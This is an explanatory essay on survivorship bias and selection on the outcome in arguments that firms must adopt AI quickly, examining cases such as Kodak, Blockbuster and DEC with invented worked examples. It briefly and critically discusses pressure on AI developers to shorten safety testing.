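# Survivorship bias in historical arguments for rapid technology adoption

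## The argument that slow adopters die, and how it is applied to AI

The laggard argument is that organisations must adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, because firms that were slow to adopt earlier technologies went out of business. Executives, consultants and government ministers often make this argument, usually citing Kodak, the film maker that digital photography overtook, and Blockbuster, the video-rental chain that lost out to Netflix. A laggard is a firm that adopts a technology after most of its rivals, or never, while an early adopter starts using it in its own operations before most of its rivals do.

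The argument is flawed because people choose slow adopters that failed as their cases. They rarely mention firms that adopted early and failed anyway, or firms that adopted late and did well. The number of these omitted firms matters to any manager deciding how soon to buy AI. It also matters to the companies that build AI, since a developer who fears ending up like Kodak has a reason to cut safety testing short.

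### The premises

Without its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. A new technology arrived and changed an industry.
2. Some firms in that industry were slow to adopt it.
3. Those firms failed.
4. AI is a technology of the same kind.
5. Therefore a firm should adopt AI fast.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The first three describe what happened to particular firms, while the conclusion is advice to firms in general. To reach it, a speaker needs to add that slowness caused the failures and that firms that moved fast did better on the whole, but speakers seldom argue for either claim.

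Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that AI will reach every industry, and the evidence for that is good. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience on a European tour that "every single company will be an AI company eventually", according to Digital Journal's *AI is coming for every company, Nvidia boss says* (2026). Huang sells the chips, so his word alone is weak evidence, but customer numbers support him. Messer (2026), in *Collective[i] cofounder* reports that the number of customers paying the AI developer Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. The second claim is that firms that adopt AI late will suffer for it, and sales figures cannot establish that. A technology can spread to nearly every company, as e-mail did, without business writers telling stories of firms that failed because they adopted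 it two years after their competitors.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a few true stories are enough to prove that slowness *can* destroy a firm that looked safe, and there is a plausible explanation for why it would. Collins, writing for the Academy of Management, quotes Wendy Smith of the University of Delaware on the "paradox of success", in which companies at the top of their market avoid risk and resist change because they have the most to lose. If Smith is right, managers of large firms already tend to delay, and frightening stories may help correct that tendency. Even a small chance of destruction could also justify hurrying, if buying AI too soon wastes some money but buying it too late destroys the company.

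That is a better argument than the one about Kodak, but it depends on how often late adopters die and how much early adopters lose. Stories about late adopters that died can't establish either, however many there are.

### Who has made the argument about AI

*Half of the Fortune 500 are gone since 2000* (Hoffman, 2025), a commentary published in Fortune on 28 September 2025, contains nearly every premise of this argument. Mike Hoffman, chief executive of the advisory firm SBI, recalls that Blockbuster invested in late fees and store layouts while customers were already buying the devices that would make it obsolete. "Netflix launched streaming in 2007," he writes. "By 2010, Blockbuster was gone." He says more than half the companies on the Fortune 500 list of 2000 no longer exist, mostly because "leaders couldn't interpret the signals fast enough". He expects AI to spread even faster, and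 warns that this time "there won't be time to recover". He criticizes companies that spend billions on "AI for AI's sake", and compares adding AI to an old process with tying a chainsaw to an axe. He advises executives to rebuild their businesses around AI, and to do so urgently.

In the same month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the argument to his own company. He told staff at an internal meeting that he was "haunted" by the fate of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), once a dominant computer maker. Nadella added, according to Tangermann in *Microsoft CEO Concerned AI Will Destroy the Entire Company*, that some of the people behind Windows NT, an operating system Microsoft released in 1993, had come from a DEC lab hit by layoffs. Product categories that Microsoft's people "may have even loved for 40 years may not matter", he said. Press accounts differ on why DEC failed.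 Tangermann blames strategic errors and competition from companies such as IBM. Only Firstpost describes a slow adopter, blaming DEC's failure to embrace new technologies such as RISC, a simpler processor design.

Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, used an older example. At the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023, he compared the regulation of AI to the Ottoman Empire's rejection of the printing press, which he dated to the reign of Sultan Selim I. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press." He said that calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers, who did not know what the machine would do, proposed to "ban it, see what happens to other societies,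 and then reconsider". He was criticising cautious governments, whereas Hoffman was criticising cautious chief executives. He did not oppose all rules either, but wanted regulators to learn the technology and workers to retrain or retire early.

By autumn 2026 the argument was common enough to be made in one line. Jeffrey Katzenberg, co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, wrote in an open letter of 23 September that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance" (quoted in Knapp (2026), *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*). Messer's article, which Fortune published on 20 November, divides companies into those that rebuild themselves on AI and those that add it as decoration, and puts software vendors such as Salesforce and Adobe in the second group. He warns that if a company follows their approach, "it will fail for the same reasons". The vendors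 have not failed yet, so Messer is predicting their failure.

Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting consultancy, gave a more mixed account at a Fortune conference on 1 October. She said large companies are "pretty late to the party", but she also saw "enormous amounts of capital" going into trial projects with no strategy behind them, and managers who lead with "fear and FOMO" (the fear of missing out). *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports her description of projects that end up as orphans and never do anything. In her account, firms are late, and the fear of being late also makes them spend badly.

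Many of these speakers have something to sell. Messer co-founded an AI company, and Hoffman and Webb sell advice. According to TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers*, Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells AI systems, told the Cisco AI Summit in 2026 that firms not ready to adopt "AI workers" quickly would be at "a huge disadvantage". He also conceded that it would take a lot of work and some risk. In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that people who make their living from the adoption of AI have an obvious interest in its seeming inevitable. Such speakers may still be right, but they have little reason to look for late adopters who did well.

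Governments also use the argument, sometimes without citing historical examples. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, the US secretary of war told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how far an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The memorandum requires officials to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The US Navy later weighed the risks of slowness and imperfect alignment the same way in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

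The memorandum does not cite any slow adopters from the past. It argues that military AI is a race against adversaries, in which one side's gain is the other's loss regardless of what happened to companies like Blockbuster. Criticism of selective examples therefore does not directly apply to it, and Eisikovits, who is sceptical elsewhere, grants that the reasoning "has real purchase" in national security. He objects that it displaces attempts to agree limits with the other side. The secretary's ranking of the two risks would need separate evidence, which the memorandum does not provide.

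Ministers elsewhere draw different lessons from history. Jitendra Singh, an Indian minister of state, said in August 2026 that India had been late to the revolution in information technology but was early to the one in AI and biotechnology, as Prokerala's *India to be key player in AI and biotechnology-led industrial revolution* (2026) reported. India still became one of the world's largest exporters of software services, so it is an odd example of the harm of being late. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the Industrial Revolution to argue for supervision. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Speakers can describe history truthfully and still reach quite different conclusions,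 depending on whether they start from the mills or the calligraphers.

### Survivorship bias and selection on the outcome

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted, when the ones that vanished would change the conclusion. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked on the vulnerability of bombers, using records of where returning aircraft had taken hits. The tempting conclusion is to put armour where the holes are. But the records covered only the bombers that came back. If the returning aircraft have few holes in their engines, the likely reason is that bombers hit in the engine went down, so the engines need the armour. (Popular versions add a scene in which Wald corrects the generals. His surviving papers on the subject are mathematical memoranda about estimating losses from the damage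 to survivors.)

Survivorship bias is one form of selection on the outcome, the wider error of choosing cases because of how they ended. A writer who collects stories of successful early adopters commits survivorship bias. Netflix is still here to write about, while the companies that made similar bets and disappeared have mostly left no one to tell their stories. Collecting stories of slow adopters that died, such as Blockbuster, is also selection on the outcome, though strictly speaking it is selection on failure rather than survivorship bias. It leaves out the slow firms that survived. These firms may be easy to find, but a company that bought a technology late and carried on doesn't make much of a story.

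### Four groups of firms

Firms can be sorted into four groups by when they adopted and how they ended. The examples in the table come from the speakers' own stories and are grouped according to the speakers' descriptions.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Netflix in streaming | BlackBerry in smartphones |
| **Late** | Apple in smartphones | Blockbuster in streaming |

The laggard argument relies on examples of early adopters that survived and late adopters that failed. It leaves out early adopters that failed and late adopters that survived. Without those two groups, we can't calculate the failure rate of either early or late adopters, so we can't compare the rates to learn whether adopting early helps.

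BlackBerry and Apple are in the table because of Smith, who listed BlackBerry with Kodak, Polaroid and Blockbuster as companies that could not keep up. "So, we see that story happen again and again and again," she said. Yet she also called BlackBerry an "amazing early force of the smartphone", beaten when brands like Apple arrived with newer technology. On that description, the early firm lost to the later one. Smith could fairly answer that BlackBerry was early to the smartphone and late to the touchscreen. But almost any failed company was late to some technology, and whoever tells the story chooses which technology to judge the firm by, already knowing how the firm ended.

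Hoffman's figure for the Fortune 500 does not avoid this problem, even though it covers a whole population of companies. It is only a rough total for the right-hand column, since companies also leave the list by merging or because others outgrow them. He does not divide the companies that left into fast and slow adopters, or count the slow adopters among those that stayed.

Whether an early adopter seems to have succeeded also depends on when one looks. Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI, describes Ford's experience in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, a commentary published under Lichtenberg's byline (September 2026). Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers, and got disappointing results. It then rehired veterans to train the systems, and returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality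 rankings. Ford would have counted as a failed early adopter when the first results came in, and as a successful one after it regained the top ranking. It is too early to classify most of today's AI projects as either. Messer cites the law firms Kirkland & Ellis and Morgan & Morgan, which committed $500 million and $1 billion to AI, as examples to follow, but those sums are planned spending, not earnings.

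### Three meanings of "early"

People who argue that slow adopters die use "early" to mean three different things, and a firm can be early in one sense and late in another.

One kind of early adoption is entering a market first. The first firm to sell in a new product category is called a market pioneer. The Blockbuster story is about this kind of adoption, because the company's supposed mistake was failing to sell streaming in time, rather than running its shops on old software. The DEC story is also about what a company offers customers, since DEC made and sold computers.

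Using a new technology early is different from entering a new market early. An insurer that puts AI into its claims department is still selling insurance. Most people who hear the laggard argument are deciding whether to use a technology, but the famous stories are mostly about entering a market. A pioneer may win customers whom later entrants cannot win away, whereas an insurer's head start in processing claims lasts only until its rivals buy similar tools. Estimating how long that takes requires evidence about claims software, which Blockbuster's history does not provide.

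The third is releasing a new AI system before rivals do, which is up to the companies that develop these systems. They can release sooner by spending less time on testing, but a faulty system may harm people who never bought anything from them.

McManus distinguishes between releasing AI and using it. He wrote just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing AI down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. McManus excluded the leading developers from his advice and said that "the rest of corporate America needs to speed up". Slower releases and faster use are compatible goals. Messer conflates the two when he treats Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion as a warning to boards that are still debating whether to renew a software contract. The valuation reflects what investors expect an AI developer to earn, so it is poor evidence of what happens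 to a customer who waits a year.

Al Olama's example fits none of the three. In his telling, the ban held back everyone in the empire at once, so there were no early adopters of printing there to compare with the late ones. The empire can only be compared with other countries, which differed from it in many ways besides their use of printing.

In practice, early release can lead to early use, as it does under the Department of War's 30-day rule. The rule is about use, but its deadline depends on when the developer releases the model. If a developer releases a model after hurried testing, the military has at most a month to find what the developer missed before the deadline for putting the model into service.

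## How selected cases make early adoption look safer than it is

The laggard argument is more misleading the more failed early adopters and surviving late adopters its examples leave out. The numbers below are invented to describe an industry in which choosing cases by their outcome would badly mislead a speaker. They do not estimate how often real firms fail.

### A thousand invented firms

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms when a new technology arrives, and 200 adopt it early while the other 800 adopt it late. Some years later, each firm has become a leader, survived as an ordinary business, or failed.

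| | Became leaders | Carried on | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 20 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| **Late** | 24 | 616 | 160 | 800 |
| **All** | 44 | 716 | 240 | 1,000 |

A business writer who goes through the 240 failures will find that 160 of them, or two thirds, were late adopters, and could fill a book with true stories about them. But late failures outnumber early ones only because there were four times as many late firms. Of the late firms, 20% failed (160 of 800), compared with 40% of the early ones (80 of 200).

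The writer confuses the share of failed firms that were late, P(late | failed), with the chance that a late firm fails, P(failed | late). The first is 67% here and the second is 20%. A manager deciding when to buy needs to know the chance of failing, but stories like those of Kodak and Blockbuster could at best indicate what share of failures were late.

Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(failed | late) = P(late | failed) × P(failed) ÷ P(late)

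For the hypothetical industry, this gives 0.667 × 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.20. The same calculation for early adopters gives 0.333 × 0.24 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40.

P(failed) and P(late) are base rates, meaning how common failure and late adoption were across the whole industry. Stories of failed firms don't provide either rate. Hoffman's Fortune 500 figure is a rough proxy for P(failed), but not for P(late).

P(late) is the more serious gap. We can check whether late firms fail more often than early ones by dividing the rule for late firms by the rule for early firms. P(failed) cancels out, but the result still depends on P(late). The next table keeps the same 240 failures, 160 late and 80 early, and changes only how many of the 1,000 firms were late.

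| Late firms in the industry | Late firms that failed | Early firms that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32% | 16% |
| 667 | 24% | 24% |
| 800 | 20% | 40% |
| 900 | 18% | 80% |

The same failures could come from an industry in which late firms ran twice the risk of early ones or from one in which they ran less than a quarter of it. If half the firms were late, as in the top row, their two-thirds share of the failures is a real warning against delay. That row is about as favourable to speed as these failures allow, because early adopters by definition move before most of their rivals and so can't make up much more than half of an industry.

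### What a survey of survivors would find

Success stories also mislead about average payoffs. In the invented industry, each leader receives a payoff of 30, each other surviving firm 10, and each failure 0. A consultant who surveys only the surviving firms will find that early adopters average 13.3 and late adopters 10.75, so early adopters seem to do about a quarter better. Across all 1,000 firms, early adopters do worse, averaging 8.0 compared with 8.6 for late adopters.

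When failed firms earn nothing, the survivors' average equals the average over all firms divided by the share that survived. That is 8.0 ÷ 0.6, or about 13.3, for early adopters and 8.6 ÷ 0.8, or about 10.8, for late adopters. For a given average over all firms, the more firms a practice causes to fail, the higher the survivors' average. In this industry, the true average for early adopters could drop to about 6.5, a quarter below the late adopters' average, before the consultant's survey showed them falling behind.

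None of this proves that waiting is better, even in the invented industry. Early adopters there were more than three times as likely to become leaders (10% against 3%), and if leaders earned 40 instead of 30, early adopters would have the higher average payoff across all firms, 9.0 against 8.9. The break-even payoff for leaders is about 38.6, so doubling the risk of failure pays on average if leaders earn roughly four times what an ordinary survivor earns. An investor with shares in all 200 early adopters might accept that risk, but the chief executive of one of them, with a 40% chance of losing the company, might not. Both need to know the failure rate to decide, and the consultant never spoke to a failed firm.

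### Denrell's undersampling of failure

In the example, early adoption lowered the average payoff but still looked good among survivors. Jerker Denrell studied the more general problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He points out that the organisations we can observe at any moment are those left after much of the original population has disappeared. Books and the business press then concentrate on the successful ones. He calls this the undersampling of failure. His main result is that a risky practice unrelated to performance in the full population can seem to improve performance among the survivors.

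In an invented industry, 200 firms would each survive and earn 10 if they changed nothing. They all adopt a practice that only widens the spread of outcomes, so 110 still earn 10, 30 become leaders and earn 30, and 60 fail and earn nothing. Together they still earn 2,000, an average of 10. But the 60 failed firms close and drop out of the trade directories, and nobody interviews their managers. The remaining 140 average 14.3, so the practice looks worth copying when they are compared with 200 similar firms that avoided it and still earn 10. It looks even better to an observer who studies only the leaders, because all 30 of them used it.

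This happens only if the practice widens the spread of results and firms with bad results leave the sample more often than firms with good ones. The second condition does not always hold. Successful start-ups also vanish when larger companies buy them, and in an industry where most of the vanished firms were successful, the practice would look worse than it is.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to a profile by Krakovsky (2004) for Stanford's business school. The presenter said these founders persisted after early failures and won support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up at the first setback, or can't persuade anyone to invest, doesn't lose much money.

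Denrell also concludes more broadly that, among existing organisations, putting resources into one thing will appear better than spreading them around, and unreliable practices will appear better than reliable ones. This matters for advice about AI because the law firms that Messer offers as models made very large commitments. A firm that runs several small trials is unlikely to lead its industry or to go bankrupt over AI, so it will rarely appear in stories of success or failure. Still, Denrell's result applies to early adoption only if adopting early is riskier than waiting. That is plausible for an unproven technology, but it needs separate evidence.

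Finance researchers had found related effects earlier, helped by being able to model prices and returns precisely. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) examined the evidence that mutual funds that did well in the past continue to do well. A volatile fund that ranked top one year and is still in the database the next must have escaped the disasters that volatile funds often suffer, so its second year will tend to look good too. The paper's numerical examples showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the reported evidence. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) showed that studying only surviving securities generally creates a false relationship between return and risk.

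According to the literature review in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026), Elton, Gruber and Blake showed that survivorship bias grows with the volatility of returns and the length of the period studied. If the same is true of firms, the survivors are least reliable as evidence in histories that follow a turbulent industry over several decades.

### Whether the survivors are at least better firms

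Firms survive partly because they are good at what they do, so copying survivors might be sensible even if the sample is biased. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) tests this idea with a simulation of 50 firms. Each firm has an even chance of being skilled or unskilled, and its performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth.

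If each firm draws new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms among survivors rises steadily, because skill helps a firm survive each period. The share also rises if each firm draws its luck once and keeps it, provided that luck follows a normal distribution. But if luck lasts and has a long tail, so that a few firms are enormously lucky, the share rises at first and then falls back to about half, where it began. In this case, firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20, because only extreme performance gets a firm through 100 periods, and it comes mostly from extreme luck.

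A firm that renews its software every few years faces something like repeated tests, and its habits may be worth copying if it has passed many of them. A firm that happened to choose the winning technical standard at the start and benefited from it for decades is closer to a case of lasting luck. The most celebrated early adopters are extreme performers, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are.

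Managers who copy survivors also become cases for later managers to observe. *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that decide one after another whether to adopt a risky project, which may be profitable or unprofitable on average. Each firm looks at the results of earlier adopters. If all results are visible, firms will eventually abandon an unprofitable project. But if successes are more visible than failures, and managers don't allow for that, all firms may keep adopting it for ever.

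Suppose a good project succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 40%, and managers hear about every success but only half of the failures. If 100 firms adopt the bad project, managers will hear of 40 successes and 30 failures, an apparent success rate of 57%, which is close to the good project's true rate. Hirshleifer and Plotkin note, alluding to the dog that did not bark in Sherlock Holmes, that a manager who knew how the news was filtered would treat silence as evidence of failure. When a company announces a large AI programme and never mentions it again, the programme probably went badly.

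### Choosing which feature to stress

A writer who has chosen the firms must also choose what to say about them. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, describe this as a further kind of selection, and illustrate it with a diagram in which some people have a rectangle around them. A writer picks five successful people, four of whom have the rectangle. Among all 17 successes in the diagram, however, only six have it, and in the full population it goes with failure more than with success. The writer has said nothing false. (They also ran an experiment which found that such examples strongly change how people bet, even when people know that someone picked the examples to fit.)

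The same thing is easy to do with the invented industry, where 20 of the 44 leaders adopted early and 24 adopted late. A speaker can name four early leaders and one late one to praise speed, or do the opposite to praise patience.

Successful firms can share features that have nothing to do with their success. Denrell gives his students the example that successful executives all brush their teeth. Firms also have so many features that some will match by accident. If a writer examines five firms for 50 unrelated features, each found in half of all firms, the chance that all five share a given feature is 1 in 32. On average, the writer will find one or two features that all five share by chance.

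The same failure can also be used to support different lessons. In Krakovsky's profile, Denrell uses Kodak and Xerox to question the popular advice that a company should focus on a single core business, since both companies had that focus and did poorly. Speakers on AI use Kodak to warn against moving slowly. Both lessons could be right, or neither, and drawing either one would first require checking how many firms with the same feature did well.

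### When a sample of successes is enough

Critics of business stories sometimes go too far and say that nothing can be learned without looking at failures. Lifchits and colleagues show when that is wrong. By Bayes' rule, P(success | early) is larger than P(success | late) exactly when

P(early | success) > P(early)

Early adopters succeed more often than late adopters if they make up a larger share of the successes than of the whole industry. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success is P(success) × P(early | success) ÷ P(early) for early adopters and P(success) × P(late | success) ÷ P(late) for late adopters. P(success) appears in both, so it cancels when the two are compared. Every firm is either early or late, so if early firms are over-represented among the successes, late firms must be under-represented.

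In the invented industry, 45% of the leaders were early adopters, compared with 20% of all firms. Those two figures show that early adopters were more likely to become leaders, but not how likely they were to fail. Anywhere from none to 180 of them could have failed without changing either figure. Early adopters were in fact less likely to survive, since they made up only 16% of the 760 survivors. A complete list of failures would also count in favour of adopting late, because late adopters made up two thirds of the failed firms but four fifths of all firms.

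The rule needs a representative sample of successes and a good estimate of how common the feature is among firms in general. Business stories rarely provide a representative sample, since the writer has usually picked a handful of firms *because* they have the feature. The estimate can also be hard to get. Lifchits and colleagues wanted to compare the college dropout rate with the rate among founders of billion-dollar companies. One article reported that 57% of students had not finished after six years but only 33% had dropped out altogether, and that the rate was 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard. "Early adopter of AI" is just as hard to define. An insurer might qualify when its staff start using a chatbot, or only once it has rebuilt its claims department, and the share of early adopters could be several times larger under the first definition.

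### Sampling failures properly

Starting from failures can also be sound, provided the researcher corrects for having selected cases by their outcome. Medical researchers often study a rare disease with a case-control study, which compares patients who have the disease with a random sample of people who don't. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the same approach to political scientists who study war. In their data on pairs of countries, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were at war. They showed that a researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, lose little precision, and save as much as 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

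For the invented industry, a researcher could study all 240 failures and one survivor in ten, chosen at random. The 76 sampled survivors would on average include 12 early adopters and 64 late firms. Without a correction, the failure rates would be 87% for early adopters (80 of 92) and 71% for late firms (160 of 224). Both are far too high because the sample leaves out most of the survivors. Counting each sampled survivor ten times gives the true rates of 40% and 20%.

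One comparison, the ratio of the early adopters' odds of failing to the late firms' odds, is right even without the correction. The odds of failing are the number of firms that failed divided by the number that did not. Among the 316 firms in the study, the odds are 80 to 12 for early adopters and 160 to 64 for late firms, so the early adopters' odds are about 2.7 times as high. Among all 1,000 firms in the industry, the odds are 80 to 120 and 160 to 640, which gives the same ratio.

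Speakers who cite Kodak and Blockbuster give examples of late adopters that failed, but no surviving firms to compare them with. Adding more failures does not fix this. They would learn more from a random sample of twenty surviving firms, which would give a rough idea of how common it was to adopt late and survive.

The controls must come from the same kind of population as the cases. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients differ in more than their cancer, because they also sought care, found a specialist and had the right tests. Comparing failed firms from the business press with firms from a company register would be the same error. Kodak and Blockbuster were very large, and most registered firms are small. The fair comparison is with other very large firms, and the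 result would then apply only to firms of that size.

Even a well-matched study would not prove that timing caused the failures. Struggling firms may adopt a new technology early as a last gamble, which would make early adoption look more dangerous than it is. Rich firms may adopt early because they can afford to, which would make it look safer than it is. A researcher therefore also needs to know how the firms were doing before they adopted.

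### Deciding who was slow

All these methods assume that someone can say which firms were early and which were late without being influenced by how the firms later performed. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives good reasons to doubt this. In February 2005 Fortune ranked Dell, the computer maker, first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later, when its results were slumping, commentators called it complacent and "reluctant to change". Rosenzweig points out that Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their dominance would not last, and had moved into storage, printers and televisions. He thinks the critics inferred complacency from the poor results. He calls this the halo effect, the habit of judging particular qualities from a general impression.

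He also describes experiments in which Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members who were told their group had done well remembered it as more open to change, which is very close to the quality that slow adopters supposedly lack.

Two bestselling management books show how selecting successful cases distorts research. *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, looked for what 43 outstanding American companies had in common, without a comparison group. It identified "a bias for action" as one shared practice. The companies included Digital Equipment, whose later fate haunts Nadella. Of the 35 companies for which Rosenzweig reports profit figures, 30 became less profitable over the next five years.

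To supply the missing comparison, Jim Collins and Jerry Porras paired each of the 18 admired companies in *Built to Last* (1994) with a respectable rival, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. But much of their information came from press articles and retrospective interviews, which the companies' success had already influenced. Over the next five years, profitability fell at 11 of the 18 and rose at only five. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline is normal among companies chosen for top performance, but thinks this one was too fast and widespread for the book to have found the real causes of success. He argues that collecting more documents would not have helped, because the errors were all in the same direction.

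The effect can be large when firms are classed as early or late adopters. Eighty early adopters failed in the invented industry. Suppose a writer who knows they failed searches their histories, finds that 60 were slow with some other technology, and relabels those 60 as late, much as one might call BlackBerry late because it was slow to adopt the touchscreen. The early group now has 140 firms, of which 20 (14%) failed, and the late group has 860, of which 220 (26%) failed. The writer can now count all 1,000 firms and still report that being late nearly doubles the risk of failure.

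## Whether the famous laggards were slow

Counting the late adopters that failed requires first establishing that they were late. Researchers can check this for Kodak, Blockbuster and DEC using product dates and accounts. The evidence of lateness is stronger for Blockbuster than for Kodak. Historians also dispute whether there was ever an Ottoman ban on printing, which Al Olama compared with the regulation of AI.

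### Kodak

Kodak engineer Steve Sasson completed a portable prototype of a digital camera in 1975. Kodak patented it but did not sell it, and went bankrupt in 2012. In the popular version, managers buried the camera to protect film, and the company failed because it had ignored the future. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history that draws on company archives, reports that managers decided against selling the camera because the pictures were poor, it would have cost too much, and they doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television.

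The experience of Kodak's rivals suggests that these reasons were sound for at least a decade. In 1981 Sony showed a prototype electronic camera with about 280,000 pixels, when a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million. Sony hoped to charge about $660, but took six more years to bring the camera to market. Canon started selling one in 1986 for $2,595, plus $6,500 for a colour printer, and a photography magazine compared the prints to photographs on cheap newsprint. At the time, 80% of the film cameras in use were priced under $50, and a digital camera would have needed more than two million pixels to match them.

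Kodak worked on the technology throughout those years. In 1986 it built the first sensor of its type with more than a million pixels, and within a year it put the sensor into a camera for laboratories and factories. In 1991 it launched the first digital single-lens reflex camera on the market. The camera was for professionals, cost $20,000 or more, and sold fewer than a thousand units in about three years. Kodak then designed and made the QuickTake 100, which Apple sold under its own name from 1994. Customers bought 80,000 in the first year, several times the total number of digital cameras sold before then. In 2004 and 2005 Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market. Kodak was also early in video, and Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, who study market pioneers, list it and Matsushita as the first companies to sell camcorders, in 1984.

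Kodak had a leading position in digital photography, but its digital business did not break even until 2003. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, explains why in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). Colour film, he writes, needed as many as 24 layers of chemicals, which machines laid down in the dark at 300 feet per minute, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. But any good engineer could buy the parts for a digital camera and put them together. Hundreds of companies entered the market and prices fell. Kodak's century of experience with film gave it little advantage, and adopting digital photography sooner would not have changed that.

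Smartphones then took most of the market Kodak had entered. Kodak had expected people to print their digital pictures at home, and in 2007 it launched inkjet printers to earn high margins on the ink. Apple released the iPhone the same year. As phone cameras improved, most people stopped needing a separate camera, and they shared pictures on screens instead of printing them. By then Kodak was paying both to build its printer business and to close down its film business, and it ran short of cash.

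Kodak had also spent heavily outside photography. It bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, mostly with borrowed money, and spent two decades trying to make money from copiers. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, said that chemicals, photography and drugs all needed capital and only film was producing much cash. Kodak sold the drug business in 1994 and the copier sales and service business in 1996 to concentrate on photography. Kodak had tried drugs before Fujifilm, which management writers often praise for surviving the end of film by moving into other products, including drugs and cosmetics.

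Shih has an interest in defending a business he ran, but Vinokurova and Kapoor, who have no such interest, reach much the same view. Neither account clears Kodak completely. Shih concedes that its managers did not fully recognise what digital pictures would do to photo printing, and that some managers from the film business fought for control of the new products. In 1992 Kodak launched the Photo CD, a disc that held high-resolution scans of a customer's film. Kodak's managers thought it offered better pictures than a digital camera could, but it also kept customers buying film. Shih arrived only in 1997. A reader who had worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, pointed to the years before Shih came in a comment on MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*.

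### Blockbuster

Hoffman says that Netflix launched streaming in 2007 and Blockbuster was gone by 2010, but he omits Blockbuster's online business. Longer versions of the story add a meeting at which Blockbuster turned down the chance to buy into Netflix. According to Raconteur, the Netflix co-founder Marc Randolph says that he and Reed Hastings offered 49% of the company for $50 million in 2000, and that Blockbuster's executives laughed them out of the room. Frankel reports in *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff?* that, in Hastings's own book, Hastings offered the whole company for $50 million in 2002. John Antioco, Blockbuster's chief executive at the time, says the rebuff didn't happen. Even if it did, a company can decline to buy a small rival and still adopt the rival's technology.

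Blockbuster did adopt online DVD rental, though late. Netflix began renting DVDs by post in 1998, and Blockbuster opened its own online service in 2004. From late 2006, Blockbuster's online customers could also swap their discs in its shops, which Netflix could not match. The offer was expensive for Blockbuster but was clearly attracting customers, and in the second quarter of 2007 Netflix lost subscribers for the first time. In *CEO Leaves Blockbuster, Problems Stay*, written in March 2007, McIntyre (2007) treated Blockbuster as having already responded to postal rental, and named digital delivery by companies such as Apple, Amazon and Movielink as the next threat. Blockbuster bought Movielink five months later.

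By then Blockbuster was in a fight over control of the company. The investor Carl Icahn had bought nearly 10 million shares. In *Blockbuster's Former CEO on Sparring with an Activist Shareholder*, Antioco describes losing a shareholder vote to Icahn and then having to carry out his own strategy against opposition on the board. The two men argued about everything from strategy to Antioco's bonus, and Antioco left in 2007. His successor, James Keyes, put less money into the online service. Antioco later called this one of the luckiest breaks in corporate history for Netflix. He believed the service would have had 10 million subscribers by 2011 if Blockbuster had kept going, according to VideoNuze's *Former Blockbuster CEO and Investor Square Off Over Company's Failure*.

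Blockbuster was also heavily in debt. When it separated from its parent company, Viacom, in 2004, it borrowed to pay shareholders a special dividend of about $900 million. It still had nearly $1 billion of debt when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2010. With rental income falling and thousands of shops to pay for, it had little money left to build an online business.

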